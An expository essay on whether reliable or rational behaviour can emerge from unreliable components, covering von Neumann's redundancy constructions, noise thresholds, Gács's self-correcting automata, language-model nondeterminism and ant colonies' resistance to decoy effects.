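# Whether Rational Behaviour Can Emerge from Unreliable Components, and What That Implies for Learned Systems

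## What the question asks

A computer adds two numbers correctly even though heat and neighbouring wires push its voltages slightly above or below their intended values. Each logic gate, a small circuit that computes a step such as AND or NOT, responds to any voltage in a high band as a 1 and any voltage in a low band as a 0, then sends out a clean signal, so small disturbances don't accumulate from one gate to the next. A person, however, can make a bad decision even when their neurons are working normally. For example, a healthy person who watches a fair coin land heads five times might bet a month's wages on tails, at slightly worse than even odds, because they think tails is "due".

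The computer does better than its parts, while the gambler does worse. Engineers, biologists, economists and AI researchers have asked how a whole can do better than its parts. It is easy to confuse two different questions when asking this.

One question is whether a machine can reliably compute a function f chosen in advance, such as addition, when its components sometimes fail. Suppose each component fails with probability ε whenever it operates. The machine is reliable if, for every input x, it outputs f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. This definition doesn't require f to be worth computing, so a machine can be reliable even if f is the gambler's rule, "bet against the last run".

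The question about rationality has no such f. It is whether the beliefs and choices of the whole can meet a standard of good belief and good choice when those of the parts do not. This standard does not apply to many components. A logic gate can be unreliable but hardly irrational, because it has no preferences, whereas an ant or a committee member can be both.

The two questions coincide when someone can write the rational choice down as a function. If a formula gives the right bet, a machine that reliably computes it will bet rationally. Learned systems are the hard case because their behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data or reward, not from a written specification. Even if such a system is guaranteed to compute its function faithfully, the function may not be a good one.

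### Consistency and success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes seven meanings of "rational" and raises the possibility of retiring the word. Two of these meanings are central to this subject. The first is consistency, or coherence, among a set of choices or beliefs. For example, preferences do not run in a circle, probabilities add up, and the choice stays the same when the same options are worded differently. The second is success in reaching true beliefs or achieving goals. The contrast goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who distinguished the coherence of judgments from their correspondence with fact. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, argues that later writers stretched both terms until they confused people, and proposes speaking of following rules and attaining goals instead. One reason writers stretched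 the terms is that preferences, unlike beliefs, cannot be true or false, so success has to cover more than accuracy.

Beliefs can be coherent without being accurate, and the reverse. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% probability that it does, has coherent beliefs. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig use this example in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) and cite an estimate that a similar belief in Thabo Mbeki's South African government led to about 330,000 deaths because treatment came too late. Someone who gives a 99.9% probability that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% probability that it does not is incoherent, because the two add up to 100.9%, but those beliefs would have led to the right policy.

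Similarly, choices can be successful without being consistent. Arkes and colleagues describe a model of an animal that must feed through the winter on patches with different chances of food and different risks from predators. It burns one unit of energy per time step, can store at most 40, and dies at zero. When its reserves lie between 15 and 38, it best serves its survival and reproduction by choosing patch B over patch A, C over B, and A over C. These choices are circular, which violates the textbook definition of rationality, but an animal that avoided the circle would do worse.

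It is less clear how often the two senses diverge in practice. Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that had compared them on a decision of real consequence. Researchers asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer, then checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study covered only one topic and one profession.

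The classic argument on the other side is the money pump. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original goods and less money. The same paper reviewed 107 articles and found no demonstration of anyone whom a trader had kept exploiting in this way. It also reports experiments in which traders did exploit people whose choices contradicted the prices they had named. In one of these, the rate of such reversals began at 33%, halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after the ninth. The paper interprets this as evidence that people learn to avoid the loss. The result also suggests that people do lose by being inconsistent when an opponent can profit from it, since otherwise they would have little to learn. Inconsistency also guarantees some error, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, though a consistent set of beliefs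 may still contain any number of errors.

Either sense is hard to apply to a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) focuses on coherence and finds it unclear what a model's degrees of belief would be, which makes it hard to judge whether they are coherent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, observe that such models look irrational because people judge them by measures other than the ones they were trained on. That may well be the cause, but a doctor who relies on a model's answer still needs it to be true, whatever the training goal was.

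### Broken machines and wrong answers

Turing (1950) argued that the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes rested on a confusion between two kinds of error. Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design. Errors of conclusion occur when the machine works as designed but its output is false, which is possible only if somebody has attached a meaning to the output. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" may have no fault. As a less contrived example, Turing imagined a machine that draws general conclusions from experience, as people do, and so must sometimes draw wrong ones. His human example was the English child who has met only English speakers, decides that everybody speaks English, and concludes that it is silly to learn French.

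Redundancy, the use of more components than a faultless system would need, is a remedy for errors of functioning because it lets the machine keep computing its function when some parts fail. It does not correct an error of conclusion that the design itself produces. If a machine's design makes it type "0 = 1", a hundred copies will all type the same thing, and a majority vote among them will not remove the error.

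Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a system can be rational at one level and irrational at another. In his account, a neuron correctly sums its incoming signals and fires when the sum passes a threshold, yet people made of such neurons get sums wrong, hold absurd beliefs and forget where they left their keys. He was answering those who thought that a computer could never be confused because its circuits are logical. His picture of the neuron is idealised. Turing had already noted that a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. But Hofstadter's conclusion requires only that a mistake in thought can occur without a mistake in the cells.

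The choice of level also determines what counts as a component failure. Suppose a program splits a long task into steps and sends each step to a language model. If the model is the system being studied, a wrong answer is an error of conclusion, since the chips computed exactly what the model's parameters specify. If the system is the whole program, the model is one of its components, and the same wrong answer is a component failure. Much of the hope for learned systems rests on this second view, because the methods that compensate for failed gates may also compensate for wrong answers. Whether they do depends on how the errors are distributed.

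### How errors fall

Random error varies from one try to the next. Put a 500-gram bag of flour on a cheap kitchen scale several times and it may show 497, then 504, then 499. Systematic error recurs in the same direction: a scale with a bent spring shows about 520 every time. Statisticians call the size of the scatter the variance and the constant offset the bias, and for squared error the two add up:

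expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is whatever no method could predict. Repetition affects the two differently. If single readings scatter with a standard deviation of 5 grams, the average of 25 independent readings scatters with a standard deviation of only 1 gram, because the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of readings. The 20 grams from the bent spring stay where they were. Nor is a steady procedure thereby a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an estimator that answers 7 to every question; its variance is zero, and it is right only when the answer happens to be 7.

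Components' errors are independent if one component's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. If three smoke detectors each give the wrong signal on one day in ten, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Errors are correlated if they tend to occur together. If the three detectors share a power supply that causes all their failures, each still fails at random on one day in ten, but all three fail on the same days, so the vote is wrong 10% of the time.

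Components can make correlated errors even when they are not physically connected. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a night-time accident was Blue. How likely is it that the cab was Blue? The probability that a cab is Blue and correctly identified is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and the probability that it is Green and mistaken for Blue is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, so the answer is 0.12 / 0.29, or about 41%. Several hundred people answered versions of this question, and in every version both the most common answer and the median were 80%. A vote among them would also have returned 80%, because they all made the error for the same reason, neglecting how rare Blue cabs are, and adding more people did not remove it. According to the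 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics dispute that 41% is correct, since the problem leaves open how to weigh testimony. If they are right, the experimenters made the error, but we still cannot determine which side is wrong from the fact that the respondents agreed.

### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model reads text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of existing text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. OneManyNone, the pen name of a computer scientist who has worked on machine learning at Amazon and Google Brain, describes this stage in *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* as training to imitate, in which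 the model gets the same reward for predicting a losing chess move as for predicting a winning one. In later stages, called post-training, people or automatic checks score the model's own answers, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely, so the model can be rewarded for winning. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, so "imitation" describes the first stage better than it describes the whole process.

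The software produces an answer by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The same question may lead to different draws the second time, so some of a model's error is random in the sense above. This variation is part of the design, so it is not an error of functioning. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one.

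Even then, commercial services may return different answers to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In a standard number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how this affects users. A server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chip splits up its sums. The tiny differences in rounding can change which of two tokens the model chooses. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect by rewriting the operations involved so that batch size no longer affects them.

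Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer makes the result repeatable, but not necessarily correct. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and spreads the remaining probability over many wrong ones. The most common answer will then almost always be right. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6, the procedure will almost always return that wrong answer, and by a clear majority.

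### Four views and what divides them

The oldest answer comes from engineering. John von Neumann's construction of the 1950s makes a dependable circuit out of gates that fail at random, and on this view redundancy can achieve almost any level of reliability if the parts are good enough to start with. A second answer comes from biology, where experiments on ants choosing nests suggest that a group can choose consistently even when its members do not. Learning theorists answer that training can combine many weak predictors, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. Sceptics reply that the analogy fails for learned systems. OneManyNone holds that a language model's rationality copies the rationality in its training text and is therefore brittle, and a sceptic can add that more copies of a brittle system will tend to fail in the same place.

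Much of this disagreement is about empirical questions. Does the result for circuits hold for neurons and neural networks, whose signals vary continuously and are not restored to 0 or 1 at every step? Can voting and checking keep a task free of errors over thousands of steps, when a single error may ruin the rest? Do different models trained on much the same text make the same mistakes? And do language models make choices and update beliefs consistently enough to count as rational in either sense?

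## First view: redundancy can make a reliable machine from unreliable parts

On the first view, a machine's reliability depends more on how its parts are arranged than on how good each part is. Once the parts meet a fixed standard, a designer can make the machine as reliable as required by adding more of the same parts, and the number of extra parts grows slowly as the required reliability rises. This reliability comes from the machine's organisation, since no single part is that reliable.

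The view goes back to five lectures that John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) treats error as "an essential part of the process under consideration", as important to building an automaton as the logical plan, rather than as an accident. He thought error should have a thermodynamic theory, like the one Claude Shannon and Leo Szilard had given for information, and admitted that his own treatment fell far short of one.

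His first example shows what happens without any precautions. Write f for the probability that a gate fails each time it operates (the letter no longer stands for the target function). A gate stores a 1 by sending its output back to its own input, over and over, and each failure flips the stored value. After s cycles the probability that the value is still right is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2f)^s.

With f = 0.01, this is about 57% after 100 cycles and almost exactly 50% after 500. Von Neumann described the outcome as irrelevance more than falsehood. The memory's output no longer depends on its input, whereas a memory that was always wrong would still be useful because its owner could reverse every answer.

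### A vote that can itself fail

Suppose three lines carry copies of one signal, and each copy is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A majority gate outputs whichever value at least two of its three inputs have. If the gate itself never fails, its output is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or when all three are, which has probability e³. The new error is the sum:

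e′ = 3e² − 2e³.

One vote reduces an error of 0.1 to 0.028, as with the three smoke detectors. If a second vote combines three independent lines that each have an error of 0.028, the error falls to 0.0023, and a third round reduces it to 0.000016. Repeated voting brings the error towards zero as long as it starts below 1/2.

That is error correction with a faultless corrector, and a builder who has only faulty gates must also count the votes with faulty gates. Let the majority gate fail with probability f, independently of its inputs. Its output is now wrong if most copies are wrong and the gate works, or if most copies are right and the gate flips the result. Adding the two cases gives

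e′ = (1 − f)(3e² − 2e³) + f(1 − 3e² + 2e³) = f + (1 − 2f)(3e² − 2e³).

With f = 0.01, an initial error of 0.1 falls to 0.0374, then 0.0140, 0.0106 and 0.0103, where it stays. A line that starts with no error rises to the same level.

For larger f the vote stops helping, and it is easiest to see why by measuring how much better than a coin toss a line is. Put e = 1/2 − d, so that d is the line's edge over chance. The formula becomes

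d′ = (1 − 2f)(3d/2 − 2d³).

Voting multiplies a small edge by 3/2, and the gate's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2f. The edge can grow only if the product of the two exceeds 1, which requires f < 1/6. With f = 0.2 the product is 0.9, and an error of 0.1 climbs to 0.217, 0.272 and 0.309 on its way to 1/2. Below 1/6, the cubic term eventually stops the growth, and the error settles at

e = 1/2 × (1 − √((1 − 6f)/(1 − 2f))),

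or roughly f + 3f² when f is small. For f = 0.01 this gives the 0.0103 found above.

The settled error is always a little more than f, however the earlier gates are arranged, because the machine's answer comes from a last gate that itself fails with probability f. If that gate fails 1% of the time, about 1% of the answers are wrong, even if a million earlier gates have checked one another's outputs.

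The limit of 1/6, however, applies to gates that only vote on copies of the same signal. The inputs to a gate that computes something can differ even when all of them are correct, so one wrong input can make the output wrong. In the worst case, the error rates of all three inputs add up. Von Neumann therefore made each computing step work on the results of earlier votes, and showed that errors stay under control if f is below 0.0073. At that limit, the final error is about 6%. A final error of 2% requires gates that fail at most 0.41% of the time.

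This method proved that errors can be controlled, but it needs too many gates to be practical. It roughly triples the number of gates for every step in the longest chain of operations. Von Neumann did not consider a calculation 160 steps deep excessive, but it would need about 3^160 gates, or 2 × 10^76, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles instead of lines

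Von Neumann's second construction, multiplexing, avoids both the first construction's rapid growth in components and its dependence on a single final gate. A bundle of N lines carries each signal. If at least 93% of the lines are at 1, the bundle represents 1, and if at most 7% are, it represents 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

He worked out the details for the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1 and from which any logical function can be built. A multiplexed NAND has two stages. The first, the executive organ, does the computing with N gates side by side, where gate i takes line i from each of the two input bundles. Suppose both bundles mean 1, but 7% of the lines in each are wrong, the most the scheme allows. A gate then gets at least one wrong input with probability 1 − 0.93² = 13.5%. If the gates themselves fail 0.5% of the time, about 13.9% of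 the output lines are wrong. The output should mean 0, but this error rate puts it in the forbidden zone.

The second stage, the restoring organ, repairs the drift. It splits every line in two, shuffles the copies, and feeds them in pairs to N further NAND gates, then does the whole thing again. The first layer inverts the signal and the second turns it back. If a fraction α of the lines carries a 1 at the start, then with perfect gates the fraction at the end is

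1 − (1 − α²)² = 2α² − α⁴.

This pushes any fraction below 61.8% towards 0 and any fraction above it towards 1. In the example, 13.9% falls to about 3.8%, and failures in the restoring gates then raise it to 5.2%. That is below 7%, so the bundle can be used in the next operation. Majority gates can do this too, with each line split in three and a threshold of 50%. Von Neumann compared the arrangement with electrical circuits in which some vacuum tubes carry out the logic and others only amplify.

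The shuffle matters because voting works only among independent errors. After the split, both copies of a line are in the same state, so if they went to the same gate, it would be comparing a line with itself. The damage gets worse over repeated cycles. Without a shuffle, a multiplexed memory that feeds each line back to its own starting position is just N separate memories, each decaying as fast as a single one would. Von Neumann called for a "random permutation" of the lines but had no proof that any particular permutation would work. He suggested, as a plausible candidate, labelling each line with a string of binary digits and sending it to the position whose label is the same string with the last digit moved to the front.

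When a bundle of N lines carries each signal, one fault spoils one line, and the operation malfunctions only if more than 7% of the lines in a bundle are wrong at once. For gates with f = 0.005, von Neumann estimated the following chances that one multiplexed operation malfunctions.

| Lines in a bundle | Probability of malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
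| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated the figures and got values up to about five times higher, but fewer than a thousand extra lines would offset the difference. If f is 0.0107 or more for the gates, this method cannot bring the risk of malfunction below some fixed level, however large the bundle.

Von Neumann applied the estimates to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, the computer must perform about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, so each can have only a 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ probability of malfunctioning. This requires bundles of N = 14,000 lines. Since every original gate becomes 3N gates, the machine would grow to about 105 million tubes, and von Neumann called the technique impractical for the technology of his day. However, raising N by only a quarter,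 to 17,500, would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

His second example was the human nervous system, which he assumed had 10¹³ basic units, each active ten times a second. To make only one serious error in 10,000 years, it would need bundles of about 28,000 lines. Allowing one every six months lowers this only to 23,000. He thought such numbers reasonable for parts as small as neurons, though he doubted that the brain works this way.

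One might object that this only moves the problem of the last gate, since a user who wants a single yes or no needs a component to read the bundle, and that component can fail too. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, replies that his machines need decoding only when an outside observer interprets the result. Until then the information can stay in its redundant form, and the output of one computation can serve directly as the input of the next. This is a fair answer for anything that happens inside the machine, but the observer still needs a dependable way to read the final result.

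### How bad the parts may be

Von Neumann's limits of 0.73% and 1.07% depended on his constructions, and he said that the first had "no absolute significance". Later work has replaced them with exact thresholds, mostly for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proved that the threshold for gates with three inputs is exactly 1/6, the figure the simple vote gives. Formulas built from these gates can compute every logical function with an error below some fixed bound under 1/2 if and only if the gates' error rate is below that threshold.

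The impossibility half of the proof uses the fact that each gate takes only three inputs. At most 3^(L−1) input variables can enter a formula within its last L − 1 layers, so if a function depends on more variables than that, at least one must pass through L or more faulty gates to reach the output. When the other inputs are fixed so that the answer depends on this variable, its value has to survive all of those gates. Hajek and Weller showed that when f is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves the value better than a majority gate does, and that even through a chain of majority gates, the chance of recovering it falls towards that of a coin toss as L grows. This holds however many spare gates the designer adds, so redundancy can't make the formula reliable at these error rates.

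Gates with two inputs have less room for voting. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found that the noise threshold for formulas of NAND gates is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. They report that the best earlier figure, adapted from von Neumann's argument, was about 1.2%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that adding other kinds of two-input gate does not raise the threshold. He could only conjecture the same value for general circuits, where one gate may feed several others. He cites a bound that rules out reliable computation by such circuits above roughly 14.6%.

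Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. A vote of five multiplies a small edge over chance by 15/8, compared with 3/2 for a vote of three, so the same reasoning gives a limit of 7/30, or 23.3%. This agrees with the exact thresholds for formulas that *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) establishes for every odd number of inputs. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to majority gates of any size and calculates how large a gate suffices for a given level of reliability.

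Circuits can also tolerate more failures when their signals have more than two possible values. In *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) let each line carry a third value, besides 0 and 1, to signal that something had gone wrong, which does less harm than passing on a guess. Two-input gates of this kind can compute reliably at failure rates up to 1/6, nearly twice the limit for ordinary two-input gates.

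These thresholds mark where reliable computation becomes possible, but a builder would not want to work near them. Evans and Pippenger estimate that the number of correcting layers grows without bound as f approaches the limit. The redundancy needed stays modest when f is comfortably below the limit.

### What reliability costs as machines grow

According to Gács, von Neumann's bundles need on the order of n log n faulty gates to do the work of a circuit of n perfect ones. A larger circuit has more opportunities to fail, so each operation has to be more reliable. The chance that an operation fails falls exponentially as its bundle grows, so the size of each bundle only has to grow in proportion to log n.

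Some functions do need logarithmic redundancy. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, proved this for parity, the function that is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Changing any single input changes the answer, so the circuit must keep track of every one. Suppose m wires bring in each input and each wire fails with probability δ. All m copies of a given input are wrong with probability δ^m, so with n inputs the expected number lost is nδ^m. To keep that number small as n grows, m must grow like log n. The paper repairs a proof from the 1970s that had reached the same conclusion by questionable steps.

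Parity is close to the worst case. Pippenger and colleagues also report that logarithmic redundancy is enough for every logical function, and that a constant factor is enough for a broad class of functions, however large the circuit. Both are far smaller than 3^160, although a constant factor can still be large, as it was for the tube computer.

Correction also takes time. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise*, proved that formulas must compute more slowly when their gates fail, but how much more slowly is less clear. For gates that fail once in a thousand operations, Hajek and Weller calculate that von Neumann's method devotes about 31% of the layers to correction, while the best lower bound they knew of required only 0.2%.

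### Stored information decays

The circuits described so far process a signal once and deliver an answer. A computer also has to store information while it works, and Gács (2018), in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, starts from the observation that anything stored in faulty parts decays unless the machine actively maintains it. Gács points out that running two computers and comparing them from time to time doesn't solve the problem, because over a long enough interval faults will almost certainly strike both. The correcting mechanism has to be present in every part and work all the time.

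Gács also saw a weakness in von Neumann's circuits. They depend on an intricate pattern of connections, which von Neumann had to assume was immune to error. In a large machine, many of the wires would have to be long, and a long wire fails more often than a short one. Gács turned to cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all follow the same rule. Each cell repeatedly updates its state based on its nearest neighbours, so all the connections are short.

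The task is to store one bit by setting every cell to 0 or every cell to 1. In a single row of cells, the obvious rule is for each cell to take the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. This corrects a single wrong cell, but two adjacent wrong cells stay wrong because they form a majority in each other's neighbourhood. If cells fail with probability p, such groups of wrong cells build up, and the row loses its bit after about 1/p² steps. Gács expected this result in 1986, and his later paper reports that other researchers have since proved it.

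The mathematician Andrei Toom discovered a rule that avoids this problem on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell takes the majority among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The cell at the north-eastern corner of an island of wrong cells has correct neighbours to the north and east, so it recovers, and the island shrinks from that corner until it disappears. Toom proved that an infinite grid can store a bit indefinitely in this way if faults are rare enough. *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays* (Gács, 1989) cites experiments by Charles Bennett in which the rule appeared to work with fault rates up to about 5%, whereas the best proof at the time needed a rate of about one in ten million.

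Adding a third dimension gives a complete computer. Each cell of an ordinary one-dimensional computation becomes a slice of identical copies, and the machine alternates between Toom's vote within the slices and computation across them. Gács calls this the simplest proposed design for reliable computation, but it can't be built to arbitrary size. Every correction erases a mistake, which gives off heat, and heat from the middle of a large block would have no way to escape.

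Gács needed a hierarchy to do this in one dimension, which most researchers in the field had expected to be impossible. Cells form blocks, and each block runs a program that makes it behave like one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. Blocks of those cells simulate a third automaton, and so on. Damage at one level appears at the next only if at least two separate faults occur close together, so a fault rate of ε becomes roughly ε². A rate of one in a thousand would become about one in a million, then one in a trillion. The hierarchy exists only in the states of the cells, so faults damage it too, and the cells must constantly rebuild it. The proof is extremely long. Nearly four decades later, *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024) could report only a partial simulation of a version of the machine.

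Gács's result is the most striking support for the view that reliability comes from organisation. Faults could not alter the structure of von Neumann's machine, but in Gács's the structure that corrects errors is made of the same perishable states as the data. Gács suspects that living things have a similar need to preserve information. He argues informally that nothing outside biology and human society seems able to preserve even 300 bits over very long periods, and that much of the complexity of organisms may come from this need. This is a conjecture, since his theorems concern only automata.

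### What the theorems assume

All these results require components to fail less often than some threshold. Many, including the proofs of the exact thresholds for formulas, also require every gate to fail with exactly the same known probability. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". The proofs rely on two errors sometimes cancelling, so the designer has to know how often errors occur, and a gate that fails less often than expected can disrupt the cancellation. *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible* (Unger, 2010) shows that, for formulas of two-input gates, there is a failure rate below 8.9% at which reliable computation is possible if every gate fails at exactly that rate, but not if that rate is only an upper limit. Reliable computation is still possible if the upper limit is low enough, so the view holds, but with lower thresholds. For three-input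 gates with only an upper limit on their failure rate, Hajek and Weller could place the threshold only between 8.4% and 16.7%.

Faults must also be independent, or nearly so. Von Neumann thought it more realistic that failures depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he assumed independence because it was simpler. Gács needs only the weaker condition that, for any set of k places and times, the probability of faults at all of them is at most p^k, where p is small. This allows some dependence, but the three smoke detectors that share a power supply all fail together with probability 0.1, and for p³ to be that large, p must be at least 0.46. Under this condition, they count as barely more reliable than coin tosses. The same would apply to a vote among several calls to a language model that share a blind spot.

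The faults in Gács's work are also transient. A fault briefly changes a cell's state, and then the cell follows its rule again. Gács expected many of the techniques to carry over to permanent faults, though researchers had studied that case less thoroughly.

Some part of the machine must always be free of faults. In von Neumann's design, this is the wiring plan, including the shuffles. Gács reduced it to the rule that every cell follows, which he imagined as something like a law of physics in a "computing crystal". If that rule is wrong, it is wrong in every cell, so no cell has correct neighbours to outvote it.

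Finally, somebody has to know what the machine should compute. Von Neumann's construction starts with a network that would compute the desired function if all its gates were perfect. The designer then counts the operations, works out how reliable each one must be, chooses the bundle size N to match, and replaces every line with a bundle and every gate with its multiplexed version. The guarantee covers only departures from the original network, so learned systems remain the hard case because nobody writes down their function first.

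## Second view: a group can choose consistently when its members do not

Von Neumann's redundancy cannot remove an error that every component makes every time, and the errors that make people and animals irrational are often like this. The second view is that some groups avoid even these errors. A group chooses through a procedure, such as a vote, a market or an ant colony's method of selecting a nest, and it can be consistent when its members are not if the procedure never requires any member to make the judgment that members get wrong.

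Much of the evidence comes from *Temnothorax* ants, which live in acorns, hollow twigs and cracks in rocks. When something destroys their nest, the colony has to choose a new one. A lone ant will also look for a home, so researchers can give the same choice to a colony and to one of its members.

### Ants and decoys

Suppose a buyer is equally drawn to two houses. House A has a big kitchen and a small yard, and house B has a small kitchen and a big yard. The buyer then sees a third house, with a big kitchen and no yard. It is no better than A in either respect, so it shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. But as *The Rational Ant* (2011) recounts, people who have seen the third house, which psychologists call a decoy, tend to favour A. Honeybees and hummingbirds make the same mistake with nectar, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making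 Than Brainy Individuals*.

The decoy effect violates a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* defines it in terms of odds. Write P(A|C) for the probability of choosing A from a set of options C. For any larger set C′ that includes everything in C,

P(A|C) / P(B|C) = P(A|C′) / P(B|C′).

If people choose A and B equally often, and 10% of them choose the decoy once it is available, the other 90% should split 45–45. A 50–40 split violates the principle, and a 55–35 split also violates regularity, the weaker principle that a new option can't make an old one more popular. Huber, Payne and Puto found that people violate both.

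Stephen Pratt, a biologist at Arizona State University, and his student Susan Edwards tested 26 colonies of the acorn ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus* in 2009. These ants prefer dark nests with small entrances. Nest A was dark but had a wide entrance, and nest B had a small entrance but was bright. The colonies chose the two about equally often. Edwards and Pratt then added a decoy that resembled one of the nests in one of these features and was clearly worse in the other. A few colonies moved into the decoy, and the rest still split evenly between A and B. With only 26 colonies, chance would typically shift the share choosing A by about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

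Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, provided the missing comparison by giving the same choice to colonies and to isolated ants. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two nests after encountering a decoy, but the colonies did not. This is better evidence than the first experiment because the decoy worked on isolated ants, so a weak decoy can't explain the colonies' consistency. Sasaki and Pratt concluded that groups can suppress systematic errors as well as filter out random ones.

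Lone ants also do badly when they have many options. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, describe an earlier experiment in which ants chose between one good nest and one bad one, or among four of each. Lone ants mostly picked the good nest from the pair, but with eight nests their choices were closer to random. *Ants are just as clever (and stupid) as people* (2014) reports that they chose a bad nest nearly 50% of the time. Colonies seldom chose a bad nest in either case.

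The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, shows a similar contrast. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (2021), researchers trained single ants to associate one scent with a 0.55 molar sugar solution and another with an equal chance of 0.1 or 1.0 molar. The average concentration was the same, but 91% of the ants chose the safe option. The researchers suggested that this was because ants perceive sweetness on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 0.32 molar solution, the square root of 0.1 × 1.0. Earlier work had found whole colonies of this species to be risk-neutral, though individuals and colonies were tested in separate studies.

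### How the counts do the comparing

A colony could avoid the decoy effect if its members never compared nests. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models a procedure without such comparisons for the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*.

A scout wanders until she finds a possible nest, then judges its quality with some error. If her estimate exceeds her fixed threshold, she accepts the nest and leads nestmates there one at a time. If it doesn't, she resumes her search and forgets what she saw. When the number of ants at one site reaches a level called the quorum, they stop leading others and start carrying the rest of the colony there. Thresholds differ from ant to ant, so one scout may accept a nest that another rejects.

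Robinson and colleagues gave the poor nest a quality of 4 and the good nest a quality of 6. Thresholds had a mean of 5, and both thresholds and errors of judgment had a standard deviation of 1. The gap between an ant's estimate and her threshold therefore has a standard deviation of √2, which puts the good nest 1/√2, or 0.71, standard deviations above the average threshold. On an average visit, an ant accepts the good nest with probability 0.76 and the poor nest with probability 0.24. If scouts find both nests equally often, about three will settle on the good nest for every one that settles on the poor nest, though none has compared them.

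The same reasoning explains why a decoy has no effect. Say that a scout's next visit is to nest A with probability v_A and that she accepts it with probability a_A, and define v_B and a_B in the same way. She settles at A rather than B with odds of

v_A × a_A : v_B × a_B.

A third nest adds a term but does not change the existing two, as the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. This fails if the third nest makes one of the old nests harder to find than the other.

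Robinson and colleagues simulated an experiment in which ants could choose between a poor nest 30 centimetres from their old home and a good one 120 centimetres away. As in the real experiment, most ants that found the good nest first stayed with it, whereas those that found the poor nest first might stay or switch. The simulated ants had no memory of any other nest, although an observer could easily think they were comparing the two. The researchers also fitted radio tags to every worker in six real colonies and gave each colony three new nests to choose from. They concluded that individual ants probably do not visit several nests and pick the best, though one visit might still influence how an ant judges the next.

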